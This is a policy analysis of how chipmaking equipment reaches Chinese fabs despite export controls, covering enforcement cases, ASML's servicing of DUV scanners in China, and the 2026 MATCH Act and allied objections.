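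Trade data could easily misrepresent these shipments. Customs officials use substantial transformation to decide a product's origin, so they might have recorded the implanters as Korean. The illegal sales would then have looked like Korean backfill.

Exyte, a German contractor that designs and builds chip factories, is the only allied company among the three cases. In a settlement signed in December 2025, it admitted that its Chinese subsidiary had arranged 13 unlicensed deliveries to SMIC's Beijing operation in 2021 and 2022. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, the deliveries contained 884 parts worth about $2.85 million. Nearly all were flowmeters and pressure transmitters for a new fab, and none were chipmaking machines. The parts came from suppliers inside China, so their transfer to SMIC would not have appeared in import statistics. Exyte discovered the problem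 and reported it to BIS, which may be why its $1.5 million penalty was about half the value of the goods.

The remaining case involves two Chinese middlemen, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology. BIS put them on the Entity List in September 2025 after determining that they had acquired, without a licence, American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing that were already on the list. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) does not give the value or dates of the purchases or explain how officials learned of them.

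BIS's official finding of prohibited supply by GMC and Jicun is weaker proof than the two settlements, because Applied and Exyte admitted what they had done, whereas BIS published only its conclusion. Listing a company also requires only a majority vote by a committee of government departments that there is "reasonable cause to believe" the company acts against American interests.

### Unlisted factories tied to listed companies

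An unlisted factory owned by a listed company can often buy equipment legally while the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the affiliates rule suspended. American sellers still cannot supply the factory if it makes advanced chips. Some of these factories are suspected of buying machines for mature chips and then sharing them with a restricted neighbour.

McGuire told Congress that GTX Semiconductor exists to get around the restrictions on its listed parent, ICRD. McGuire also said that SMIC's newer plants, which the company describes as 28-nanometre fabs, are working on chips well beyond that level, and that the unlisted chipmaker Huali is developing 7-nanometre technology. McGuire is a named witness with experience inside government, but cites no source for these claims, so outsiders cannot check them.

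*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between two SMIC plants. One plant makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other is allowed to import equipment for older chips. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, so it could spend most of them in the listed plant and cross over only when it needs a machine that the listed plant cannot buy. Patel and colleagues consider the pair "effectively one fab" for production, although regulators treat them as two.

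The track is evidence that SMIC could share machines in this way. It is reasonable to infer that SMIC does, since a company would be unlikely to build such a link without meaning to use it. Records of which wafers crossed, and at which step, would show whether the inference is correct. If the unlisted plant works on advanced chips, selling American equipment for it may still break the rules.

Other accounts of linked plants add little. Tom's Hardware reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, had complained about a track linking plants at SMIC's Shanghai site. According to the article's summary of his complaint, the track appears to join SMIC's most advanced plant to an old one that works with 200-millimetre wafers. McGuire says advanced chips use only 300-millimetre wafers, so such a link would hardly help to make them, and the summary may have confused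 two buildings. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026), a note from the consultancy Capstone, mentions linked plants as an established fact but offers no new evidence.

Such links matter more for American machines than for allied ones, because an advanced Chinese fab can generally buy ordinary allied tools directly and does not need to use a neighbouring fab's. The main exceptions are allied machines that need a licence, especially ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

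#### Huawei's network

Huawei's suspected network is larger. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to locate Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company, across the street from Pengxinwei, which was already on the Entity List. They found a similar pair in Shenzhen, where an unlisted plant called Pensun stands next to a SMIC plant. The images are good evidence of where the buildings are, but they cannot show whether anyone moves machines or wafers between them.

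The SemiAnalysis report, published in October 2024, estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment that year, 27% more than in 2023. The figure was therefore partly a forecast. It implies spending of about $5.7 billion in 2023, after almost nothing in 2022. SemiAnalysis also believed that more than half of the equipment came from American companies, which leaves less than $3.7 billion for Dutch, Japanese and all other foreign suppliers.

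The $7.3 billion estimate covers everything the network bought. Much of that buying was legal at the time, because the United States did not list several of Huawei's suspected partners until December 2024. The estimate also does not measure how many machines ended up in a different factory from the one that ordered them.

Patel and colleagues report that the memory maker CXMT was covered by the American limit for advanced DRAM in 2022. In 2023 BIS changed how it measured the relevant feature, and CXMT's existing process no longer counted as advanced. Selling CXMT the same machine for the same production line could therefore have been prohibited before the change and legal after it. In late 2025, however, McGuire described CXMT as subject to the American restrictions on expert help.

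### Allied components for Chinese toolmakers

Chinese toolmakers that have lost their American suppliers can still lawfully buy most components from allied countries. McGuire told Congress that the United States and Japan are the two largest suppliers of subsystems for chipmaking machines, such as vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators and gas-delivery units. Toolmakers often design a machine to accept competing versions of a subsystem, so a Chinese company may be able to switch from an American supplier to a Japanese one without much redesign.

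That makes backfill more likely for components than for many complete machines, and McGuire believes that allied parts have significantly weakened the American controls. But his testimony describes this legal, open trade only in general terms and gives no sales figures. Japanese component makers could provide stronger evidence by comparing their sales to each Chinese toolmaker before and after the United States listed it.

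The localization rate counts an etcher that Naura builds with a Japanese generator and Japanese pumps as a Chinese machine, even if Naura could not make it without those parts. A rising Chinese share of equipment purchases may therefore conceal continued dependence on allied suppliers.

Complete foreign machines help Chinese toolmakers too. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese fabs often set up a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's readings to calibrate the domestic one. A foreign toolmaker that legally sells to a mature fab can therefore help its future competitor develop faster.

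### Second-hand machines

A fab that closes or modernises may sell its old chipmaking machines. American export law applies to American goods wherever they are, including used machines. A South Korean fab would need a BIS licence to sell a used Applied implanter to SMIC, just as Applied would to sell a new one. Arnold & Porter advises that a machine may still count as American after being refurbished abroad.

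The rules on reselling used Dutch and Japanese machines are less clear. The Dutch licence requirement might not apply when a fab in Asia resells an ASML scanner it has owned for years. The sale's legality would depend mainly on the law of the country the machine leaves and on whether American rules cover it.

The size of this trade is hard to estimate from toolmakers' accounts and customs records. Neither covers resales inside China, and customs codes do not separate used imports from new ones. The most specific indication is the Reuters report of old ASML components in China's EUV prototype. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and even if they are right, a purchase of old parts for a laboratory would not show that China has a steady supply of working scanners.

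### The alleged EUV machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that American officials suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. According to Gore-Langton's (2026) summary of the story, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV system could be operating there. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the talks.

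Unnamed senior officials told Bloomberg they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment. They declined to provide evidence because the information was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked repeatedly whether it had proof.

ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. It said the machines are about the size of a school bus, weigh some 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. ASML considers it nearly impossible to move one unnoticed, let alone run it without the company's knowledge.

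Those practical points are strong evidence against a complete, working machine, but much weaker evidence against someone having obtained parts. ASML's statement covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it would still be true if a Chinese buyer had acquired old components from somebody else. In that case, the Reuters account of the prototype and ASML's denial could both be right.

NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026) and TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026) repeated the story but did not independently confirm it. Gore-Langton notes that American officials had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence. No one appears to have publicly confirmed the story by early December 2026. ASML has built few EUV machines, so it and its customers could in principle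 account for every one, although Bloomberg remarked that ASML had to prove a negative.

The allegation rests on a single press report about what officials believe, which does not come close to confirming a supply channel. There is firmer proof that ASML has lost know-how, since a US court ruled in 2018 that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen the company's secrets.

### How much goes undetected

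The enforcement cases prove that prohibited equipment and parts reached SMIC, but they are a poor guide to the total because they include only what investigators found. Nobody knows what share of schemes investigators uncovered. If it was half, three known schemes imply six in all; if it was one in twenty, they imply sixty. It would also be wrong to count Applied's 56 violations as 56 separate discoveries, since investigators who find one shipment in a company's records will usually find the rest.

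Applied and Exyte together illegally delivered about $121 million of goods to SMIC, roughly 0.5% of what the five leading toolmakers sold in China in 2022 alone. The $121 million is a minimum, since it excludes purchases of unknown value by GMC and Jicun.

Some schemes are also much easier to detect than others. Applied is a large American company that keeps detailed records, applies for licences and has to answer investigators. Exyte turned itself in. A small Chinese middleman has less reason to report itself, and American investigators cannot easily demand its files. All three cases concern goods under American jurisdiction, so they provide little evidence of whether anyone is breaking Dutch or Japanese rules.

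Enforcement is also slow. BIS settled with Applied three and a half years after the last violation it charged, and with Exyte nearly four years after the last delivery. Violations that began after the Dutch and Japanese controls took effect in 2023 may only now be starting to become public. The lack of well-documented cases from those years is therefore weak evidence that supply stopped.

For some machines, sales records set an upper limit on how many Chinese companies could have passed to restricted fabs. China imported about 180 immersion scanners between 2021 and 2024, so these companies cannot have passed on more than about 180 newly imported ones in those years. The true number is probably far lower, because many buyers will have kept their scanners. Setting a similar limit for components would require sales records from dozens of companies, because so many manufacturers make them.

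## Servicing and spare parts for machines already in China

The immersion scanners that China has imported need ongoing maintenance to keep printing chips. Servicing is a separate supply channel because a government can stop new sales and still let the maker service old machines. Most allied servicing in China is not resumption because it never stopped, and little of it is backfill because toolmakers mainly service their own machines. Servicing counts as allied re-supply when a Dutch or Japanese firm maintains equipment in an advanced fab where American firms are not allowed to work.

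### What keeps a scanner running

A DUV machine has tens of thousands of parts in about a dozen main groups, according to The Next Web's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. A laser sends pulses of light through a set of lenses while a stage moves the wafer at high speed and keeps it aligned to within a few nanometres. The laser's gas chamber and some optical parts wear out. A worn stage makes the machine more prone to vibration and heat drift, which worsen the alignment between layers.

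Engineers correct some of these errors by recalibrating the machine, largely through software. *Lithography*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous industry veteran Lithos Graphien, explains that many of ASML's overlay improvements came from software that corrects errors better or takes more measurements. A neglected scanner may therefore keep running and stay accurate enough for older chips, but become too inaccurate for multi-patterning.

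ASML has built a large organisation in China to service its machines and supply parts. By late 2023 it had 12 warehousing and logistics centres, a repair centre and more than 1,600 employees there, up from about 500 employees in early 2018, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said customers often phoned at two or three in the morning for help with a fault. ASML's engineers also help fabs tune their production, so a fab that lost them would lose advice as well as repairs. ASML planned to hire about 300 more people in China in 2026, including customer service and installation engineers, according to Liu's *ASML to Add 300 Staff in China This Year* (2026).

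### How many ASML machines China has

The often-repeated figure of 1,400 machines comes from Shen. He told TMTPost in November 2023 that ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China by the end of that year, since its first delivery in 1988. The source is good, but people often misread the number. It includes metrology machines, and Shen did not say how many. It also counts every machine ASML ever installed in China, so some may have stopped working long ago.

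Press coverage of Shen's remarks added to the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* had to correct its headline claim, because 600 was ASML's worldwide annual production target. The 1,400 figure is also out of date. ASML sold China nearly 250 lithography machines in 2024, and China imported at least 95 more in 2025, so the total has probably passed 1,700.

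The figure of about 350 immersion scanners is less well sourced. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), an essay on the website LithoWar, gives it as an estimate without citing a source. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, puts the number at more than 300. The two figures may come from the same source.

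Import figures make 350 plausible. China imported about 180 immersion scanners from 2021 to 2024. It imported 95 DUV systems in 2025, according to a Hong Kong news agency cited in TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Those 95 were probably immersion scanners too. China accounted for about 33% of ASML's €24.5 billion of machine sales that year, or roughly €8 billion. If the 95 had been all the lithography machines China bought, they would have averaged about €85 million each, far too much for a mix that included cheaper dry machines.

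That makes 275 scanners in five years. A total of 350 would require another 75, bought before 2021 or in 2026. This is reasonable, since Chinese fabs were already buying 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The true total could easily be 50 higher or lower, and it presumably includes scanners in foreign-owned fabs in China.

### What each government allows

American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs after October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese firms largely kept servicing them. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that allied firms still had staff at advanced fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

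Washington first tried to close this gap by persuading its allies. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said the United States was urging allies not to service "key components", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan*. The request left out less critical equipment that Chinese companies could repair themselves. Refusing to service that equipment would cost allied firms money while barely affecting Chinese production.

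Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Reuters that the company could still service restricted systems, "but not with U.S. content". Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reported that the limit applied to a small number of machines. It would presumably cover light-source parts made in California by ASML's subsidiary Cymer, whose main competitor is the Japanese company Gigaphoton. If Gigaphoton supplied an advanced Chinese fab with parts that Cymer was barred from selling, that would be one of the few clear cases of backfill in servicing.

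The Dutch licence requirement for specially designed parts, software and technology also applies to controlled machines that ASML sold before the controls existed, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed this in September 2024. ASML engineers therefore usually need a licence to fit such parts or install new software on these machines in Chinese fabs. The ministry expressly included software and technology, so Lithos Graphien's statement that Dutch licences covered only physical goods is too narrow.

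The same article cited a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for scanner parts expire at the end of 2024. Servicing seems to have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that ASML could still provide basic maintenance. Fudzilla's summary of the same report adds that ASML could not improve a scanner's overlay or raise its output by more than 1%. A rule that allows repairs but limits upgrades is hard to enforce, because a new wafer stage may both replace a worn one and work better than the original.

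### What servicing earns ASML

ASML's worldwide sales of service and field options, which include upgrades to installed machines, rose from €6.5 billion in 2024 to €8.2 billion in 2025, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. The company's forecasts for China combine machines and service, so outsiders have to estimate the service part. IO+ reports that the usual estimate is $1–1.5 billion.

That would be 10–16% of the worldwide total. The share is plausible even though China buys many scanners, because much of ASML's service income comes from EUV machines, which China does not have. The same amount would be only about a tenth of the roughly €9 billion that ASML expects to earn in China in 2026. A ban on servicing alone would therefore cost ASML much less than a ban on sales, unless Chinese customers stopped buying machines because nobody would maintain them.

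### Whether the scanners could run without ASML

Quell notes that the MATCH Act would bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. Supporters of a cut-off expect it to do serious damage. McGuire testified that without ASML's servicing China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines, but he gave no timescale and cited no source. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) write that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. They warn that China's fleet could run indefinitely if this continues. The Takshashila Institution argues in *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) that a servicing ban matters more than a sales ban, because chipmaking tools degrade quickly without constant care.

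A scanner that needs maintenance every six months can keep running if it misses a service. Lithos Graphien says ASML's immersion scanners are reliable enough to run for months without maintenance and for much longer without a new part. He expected scanners that lost their parts supply at the end of 2024 to keep working until well into 2025, and perhaps longer, but eventually to become useless. Missed maintenance would probably make the scanners less accurate before it stopped them. How soon they stop depends on whether Chinese fabs can find parts and do ASML's maintenance work themselves.

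#### Stored parts and stripped machines

Chinese fabs have had plenty of warning, and in 2024 Lithos Graphien expected them to stockpile important parts before the licences ran out. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the stocks are. ASML also keeps parts in its Chinese warehouses, but a fab could not count on getting those after a cut-off. Graphien also pointed out that restricted and unrestricted scanners share most of their spare parts, so a fab could order a part for an unrestricted scanner and fit it to a restricted one unless ASML tracked where it went.

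Fabs can also take parts from other machines. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were already doing this with consumable parts, and the Financial Times report describes components from scanners dismantled abroad reaching Chinese fabs. This works well for parts that rarely fail, but badly for parts that wear out in every machine, because the donor machine's parts are worn too. For example, if a fleet needs two new laser chambers a year for every ten scanners, stripping one of those ten yields one used chamber, which covers half a year's need at best.

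#### Independent engineers

The Financial Times report is the best evidence that people outside ASML can do difficult work on its scanners. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, have reportedly fitted new wafer stages, optical parts and sensors to immersion machines at SMIC and other advanced fabs. Replacing a stage is harder than most routine upkeep. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and ASML was still maintaining these fleets at the time, so the engineers have not had to keep hundreds of scanners running without its help.

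Chinese fabs would also need a source of new parts. The Next Web identifies optics and light sources as China's weakest areas in lithography. The Beijing company RSLaser has supplied light sources for older machines, but steady operation at high power is harder. Fabs could probably replace sensors and other electronics sooner than lenses.

The popular story that Chinese technicians broke an ASML machine by taking it apart and then called the company for help deserves little weight. Asia Times quotes it from an X post by the commentator Brandon Weichert, who named neither the fab nor a source.

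#### American machines after 2022

The closest thing to a real test of withdrawing servicing came in 2022, when American engineers left China's advanced fabs. SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, lost all access to American technology, including support from the makers of much of its etching, deposition and inspection equipment. According to McGuire, the fab was still operating three years later, and had expanded its capacity and improved its yields.

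McGuire attributes this to continued deliveries and maintenance from allied firms, which is why he wants to stop them. He does not show how many American machines still run, who repairs them or how many SMIC has replaced. The comparison with scanners is also imperfect, because a fab that loses a Lam etcher can buy another etcher from Tokyo Electron or a Chinese maker, but it has no comparable replacement for an ASML scanner. The case is good evidence that a cut-off would not shut Chinese fabs within months, but much weaker evidence that scanners would last for years.

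### An illustration of decline

The table shows a fleet of 350 scanners that loses a fixed share of its remaining working capacity each year after a cut-off. The rates are invented, so the results are an illustration of the arithmetic, not a forecast. Capacity after n years is 350 × (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the share lost each year. A loss can mean that some scanners stop or that all of them do less useful work.

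| Annual loss | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 333 (95%) | 316 (90%) | 300 (86%) |
| 15% | 298 (85%) | 253 (72%) | 215 (61%) |
| 30% | 245 (70%) | 172 (49%) | 120 (34%) |

At 5%, China would lose the equivalent of about 18 scanners in the first year. The 20 machines that Shanghai Aishengna plans to make in 2027 could make up for that loss if they worked as well as ASML's. At 30%, the first-year loss would be 105 scanners, more than China imported in 2025.

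The loss would probably not be steady. Fabs would use up their stored parts first, so it might start slowly and then speed up. A fleet that lost 5% in the first year and 30% in each of the next two would end with 163 working scanners, fewer than if it had lost 15% every year, yet anyone who judged the policy after the first year would think it had failed.

Production of advanced chips might suffer more or less than average. Multi-patterning needs the most precise overlay, so ageing scanners would become unfit for it first. But a company with both advanced and mature fabs could move its best scanners and parts to the advanced lines and let the mature lines decline.

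The effect of a servicing ban also depends on which machines it covers. McGuire proposes that BIS require any firm, American or foreign, to get a licence before servicing equipment at advanced fabs on the Entity List. The legal basis would be General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods connected with an export violation. Under this plan, a mature-node fab could still order parts and pass them to a listed fab nearby. Fedasiuk and Torres would instead restrict service on every scanner in China that meets a technical threshold, whoever owns it. That would be harder to evade but would affect far more production of ordinary chips.

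### What ASML's withdrawal could give away

@lithos_graphein, probably the same person as Lithos Graphien, argues that an ASML withdrawal would eventually help China because it would leave behind 350 scanners that Chinese engineers could service and study part by part. The scanners also produce operating data that even the fabs cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs. @lithos_graphein argues that if Aishengna obtained this data, it could learn to build the machines that export controls keep out of China.

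Chinese engineers can already take apart old ASML machines, and independent technicians already work on the stages and optics of newer ones. However, dismantling a lens does not teach anyone how to make it. The machines' operating data could be more valuable, but Chinese engineers would first have to extract and interpret it without ASML's help.

A withdrawal would, however, give Chinese fabs a reason to try Chinese parts. While ASML maintains a scanner, its owner has little to gain from risking it on an untested part. If ASML left, hundreds of scanners would need Chinese parts, and the suppliers would gain customers and practice. Chinese etching companies benefited in the same way after American suppliers left SMIC. Critics cited by IO+ also warn that fabs would take apart, modify and copy their scanners.

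The essay's claim that Washington has no need to hurry is less convincing. The essay argues that continued ASML sales will keep Chinese rivals out of the market, and cites Nikon, which makes good immersion scanners but cannot get them into advanced fabs. But Nikon's potential customers can buy freely from ASML, while Chinese fabs face export controls and pressure from Beijing to buy domestic equipment, so they have a reason to accept a worse machine. If Chinese immersion scanners reach high volume in two to five years, as UBS forecasts according to TNW, a cut-off would have its main effect on output before then, and waiting would lose much of that effect.

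Obeying a servicing ban would also put ASML at legal risk in China. IO+ reports that under Chinese decrees issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe penalties if it drops a contract to comply with another country's sanctions.

In 2024, Lithos Graphien suggested a compromise in which ASML would keep servicing restricted scanners but send them a software update that worsened their overlay to about 2.5 nanometres. The machines would still make mature chips at full speed, and ASML would keep its engineers, its income and some oversight of the machines. The update would help only if owners could not reverse it, and the engineers who already rebuild wafer stages might well try to do so.

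## What governments are signalling about future sales

A general ban on servicing ASML's scanners in China is still a proposal, but Congress may be close to passing some form of it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released a defence bill containing the MATCH Act on December 8, 2026. The act would press allied governments to match American equipment controls, and the Dutch government is trying to stop it. Such objections are weaker evidence about future sales than published rules, because a minister can protest in public and still negotiate.

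### What the MATCH Act would require

Under the sponsors' March 27 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the Commerce and State Departments would list the machines and factories they want to control, then ask allied governments to adopt matching rules. If an ally did not do so by a deadline, the United States would extend its own rules to that country's exports. Later versions of the bill keep this sequence.

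The act has separate rules for machines and factories. The machine rules impose a country-wide control on equipment that China cannot yet make in high volume at a comparable standard. The March draft covers every immersion DUV scanner "regardless of overlay", so Chinese mature-chip fabs would no longer be able to buy the NXT:1980i. It also covers some etching and deposition tools, including those for the vertical connections in stacked chips. Existing fabs in China that stay under foreign ownership, such as Samsung's, are exempt.

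The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced on April 13, counts a Chinese machine as "comparable" only if advanced chipmakers outside China would be at least as willing to use it in mass production as the market leader's machine. Sales of Aishengna scanners to SMIC would not meet that test. A company like TSMC would have to be at least as willing to use them as ASML's.

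The second set of rules bars almost all equipment from certain factories. It applies to any item that American export law covers or could cover, including a foreign machine that contains a single chip made with American technology. An advanced Chinese fab could therefore no longer buy an ordinary etcher from Tokyo Electron. The March draft applies these rules to all Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and to any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned. It also applies them to Chinese toolmakers, which would lose the Dutch and Japanese components they can still buy.

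The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), dated April 20, gives the Commerce Department several ways to impose American rules on allies that miss the deadline. These include removing the allies' current exemptions, applying General Prohibition 10 (the provision McGuire had suggested using against servicing), and restricting how foreign toolmakers use essential American parts. The act directs officials to consider DUV light sources as one such part. ASML's light sources come from California, so Washington could block a scanner's export without Dutch consent.

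The United States could lift its controls on an ally that later adopts matching rules, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those rules. In the House versions, the act expires after five years.

### How the versions differ

Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's lead sponsor, offered the April substitute in committee. In June he proposed adding similar text to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Both versions are milder than the March draft and the Senate bill.

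| | House draft, March | Senate bill, April | House substitute, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for allies to align** | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| **Possible extension** | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Exports to covered factories** | Licence required, always denied | Licence required, always denied | Licence required, denial presumed | Licence required, denial presumed |
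| **Servicing at covered factories** | Licence required, always denied | Licence required, always denied | Licence required, no stated policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |

The March draft and the April substitute differ most on servicing. The March draft would stop it at every covered factory, and its country-wide control also includes servicing, so a 28-nanometre fab that legally bought an immersion scanner years ago would lose ASML's engineers. Under the April substitute, ASML would need a licence for the same work, but officials could grant it. The substitute also requires officials to certify that applications to service machines "are reviewed under the same standard", which may mean either that all governments apply one standard or that the presumption of denial for exports also applies to servicing.

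All three House texts define servicing to include remote troubleshooting, software updates, training and maintenance advice, so ASML could not get around a ban by replacing site visits with remote support.

The April substitute also covers fewer factories. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, although it would still cover any of their plants that made advanced chips. It covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only to the extent that American rules already restricted them on January 1, 2026, which could leave out some of SMIC's newer plants. The June amendment requires officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists, and allows officials to keep their findings on allied compliance confidential.

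Events in 2023 suggest that the 240-day deadline is more realistic than the 150-day one. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached their understanding in late January of that year. Japan's rule took effect about 175 days later and the Dutch order after about 215, even though both governments had already agreed to act.

The extension may also be hard to use. An ally would need more time only if its controls still fell short of American ones, but the April and June texts bar the Commerce Department from granting the extension in a way that allows such a shortfall.

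### Where the bill stands

Baumgartner introduced the bill on April 2, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a version. By mid-July, senators planned to include the act in their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The House passed its own defence bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In August, Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that three conservative groups had asked House leaders to pass the chip measures attached to the Senate version.

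Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The defence bill released on December 8 included the act.

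The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on December 9, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news digest written by AI and reviewed by an editor. The digest also cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was likely to pass the new controls within days. The MATCH Act was not law as of December 9.

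McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. Techkoll cites a South China Morning Post report that the bill presses allies to stop servicing tools at Chinese fabs. This fits both the strict and the mild versions, since even the mild ones require a licence for servicing.

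Press accounts also differ from the House texts on the deadline. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), from late November, describes a 150-day deadline, as in the March draft and the Senate bill. If President Trump signed the act on December 20, allies would have until May 19, 2027 with 150 days, or August 17 with 240. At the 2025 rate of 95 scanners a year, Chinese fabs would import about 39 more by the May date or 62 by the August one. They would have reason to buy faster than that, and the bill's drafts mention the risk of stockpiling.

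### Supporters in Congress and the Trump administration

The bill has support from both parties. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for hawkish security policies, lists five Republicans and five Democrats among the original House cosponsors. In the Senate, Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim lead the bill, and Chuck Schumer is a cosponsor.

Supporters argue that the machines give the United States and its allies a lasting advantage. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China could not make its own chips without them, and probably would not be able to for years. This is an overstatement, because China already makes many kinds of chipmaking tool, but it is much closer to the truth for immersion scanners.

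FDD Action also argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that Chinese buyers use front companies to evade entity-based controls. The sales data support the first point for Tokyo Electron. But ASML takes few sales from American firms, so the case for blocking sales of its scanners to China has to rest on security.

The Trump administration had not taken a public position on the bill by mid-July. In the spring, CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* judged that the proposals conflicted with White House policy, because the administration wanted to preserve an economic truce before a May meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. The administration had already bargained over export controls when it suspended the affiliates rule, but that does not show whether chipmaking equipment was on the May meeting's agenda.

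The truce has not stopped every new restriction. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

To block the MATCH Act, Trump would have to veto the whole defence bill that contains it. The administration would have more influence over how the act is applied once it is law, because officials would decide which machines count as comparable and whether an ally's rules have "the same practical effect" as American ones. A reluctant Commerce Department could accept a modest change to Dutch rules as full compliance.

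CSIS also doubts that BIS could negotiate a detailed agreement, because BIS has lost many experienced officials and cut back contact with foreign governments. If talks failed for that reason, the act would still require the United States to impose its own controls, even on an ally willing to negotiate.

### Dutch and European objections

On November 26, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government opposes applying the act outside American territory. He said he was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the European Union. Ma (2026) reports his remarks in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*, an article in China's state-run Global Times that draws on Reuters, Bloomberg and the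 Dutch news agency ANP.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, People's Daily reported. Sjoerdsma planned to hold talks in Washington on December 9 and 10, according to IO+.

The Dutch government mainly argues that it must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Sjoerdsma has also accused Washington of a double standard for letting American firms sell some advanced AI chips to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. The defence bill would weaken that accusation because, according to McGuire, it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

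EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on November 30 that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". But the Commission cannot easily offer Washington an agreement of its own. CSIS notes that member states still make most decisions on export controls and enforce them. Any deal on ASML therefore depends mainly on the Dutch government.

These statements leave the Dutch government room to tighten its rules by its own choice. It did so in 2024, when it adopted its own licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and 1980i eleven months after Washington restricted them.

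The Netherlands and Japan both introduced national controls in 2023, so CSIS goes too far when it writes that they cannot control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS is more persuasive when it makes the more limited point that new rules need slow and demanding legislative work.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated in November that the proposed curbs would speed up China's development of rival machines. To show what a servicing ban could cost, Ma adds that ASML earned €3.3 billion from its installed machines in the third quarter, more than a quarter of its sales. But that figure is worldwide, and Chinese customers probably account for only 10–16% of such income.

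### Japan's exposure

The act would affect Japan mainly through its rules on factories. If Japan adopted a matching rule, or the United States imposed its own instead, Tokyo Electron could no longer sell ordinary etching and deposition tools to advanced Chinese fabs. Canon and Nikon could also lose some business, but neither sells many of the immersion scanners that the act singles out.

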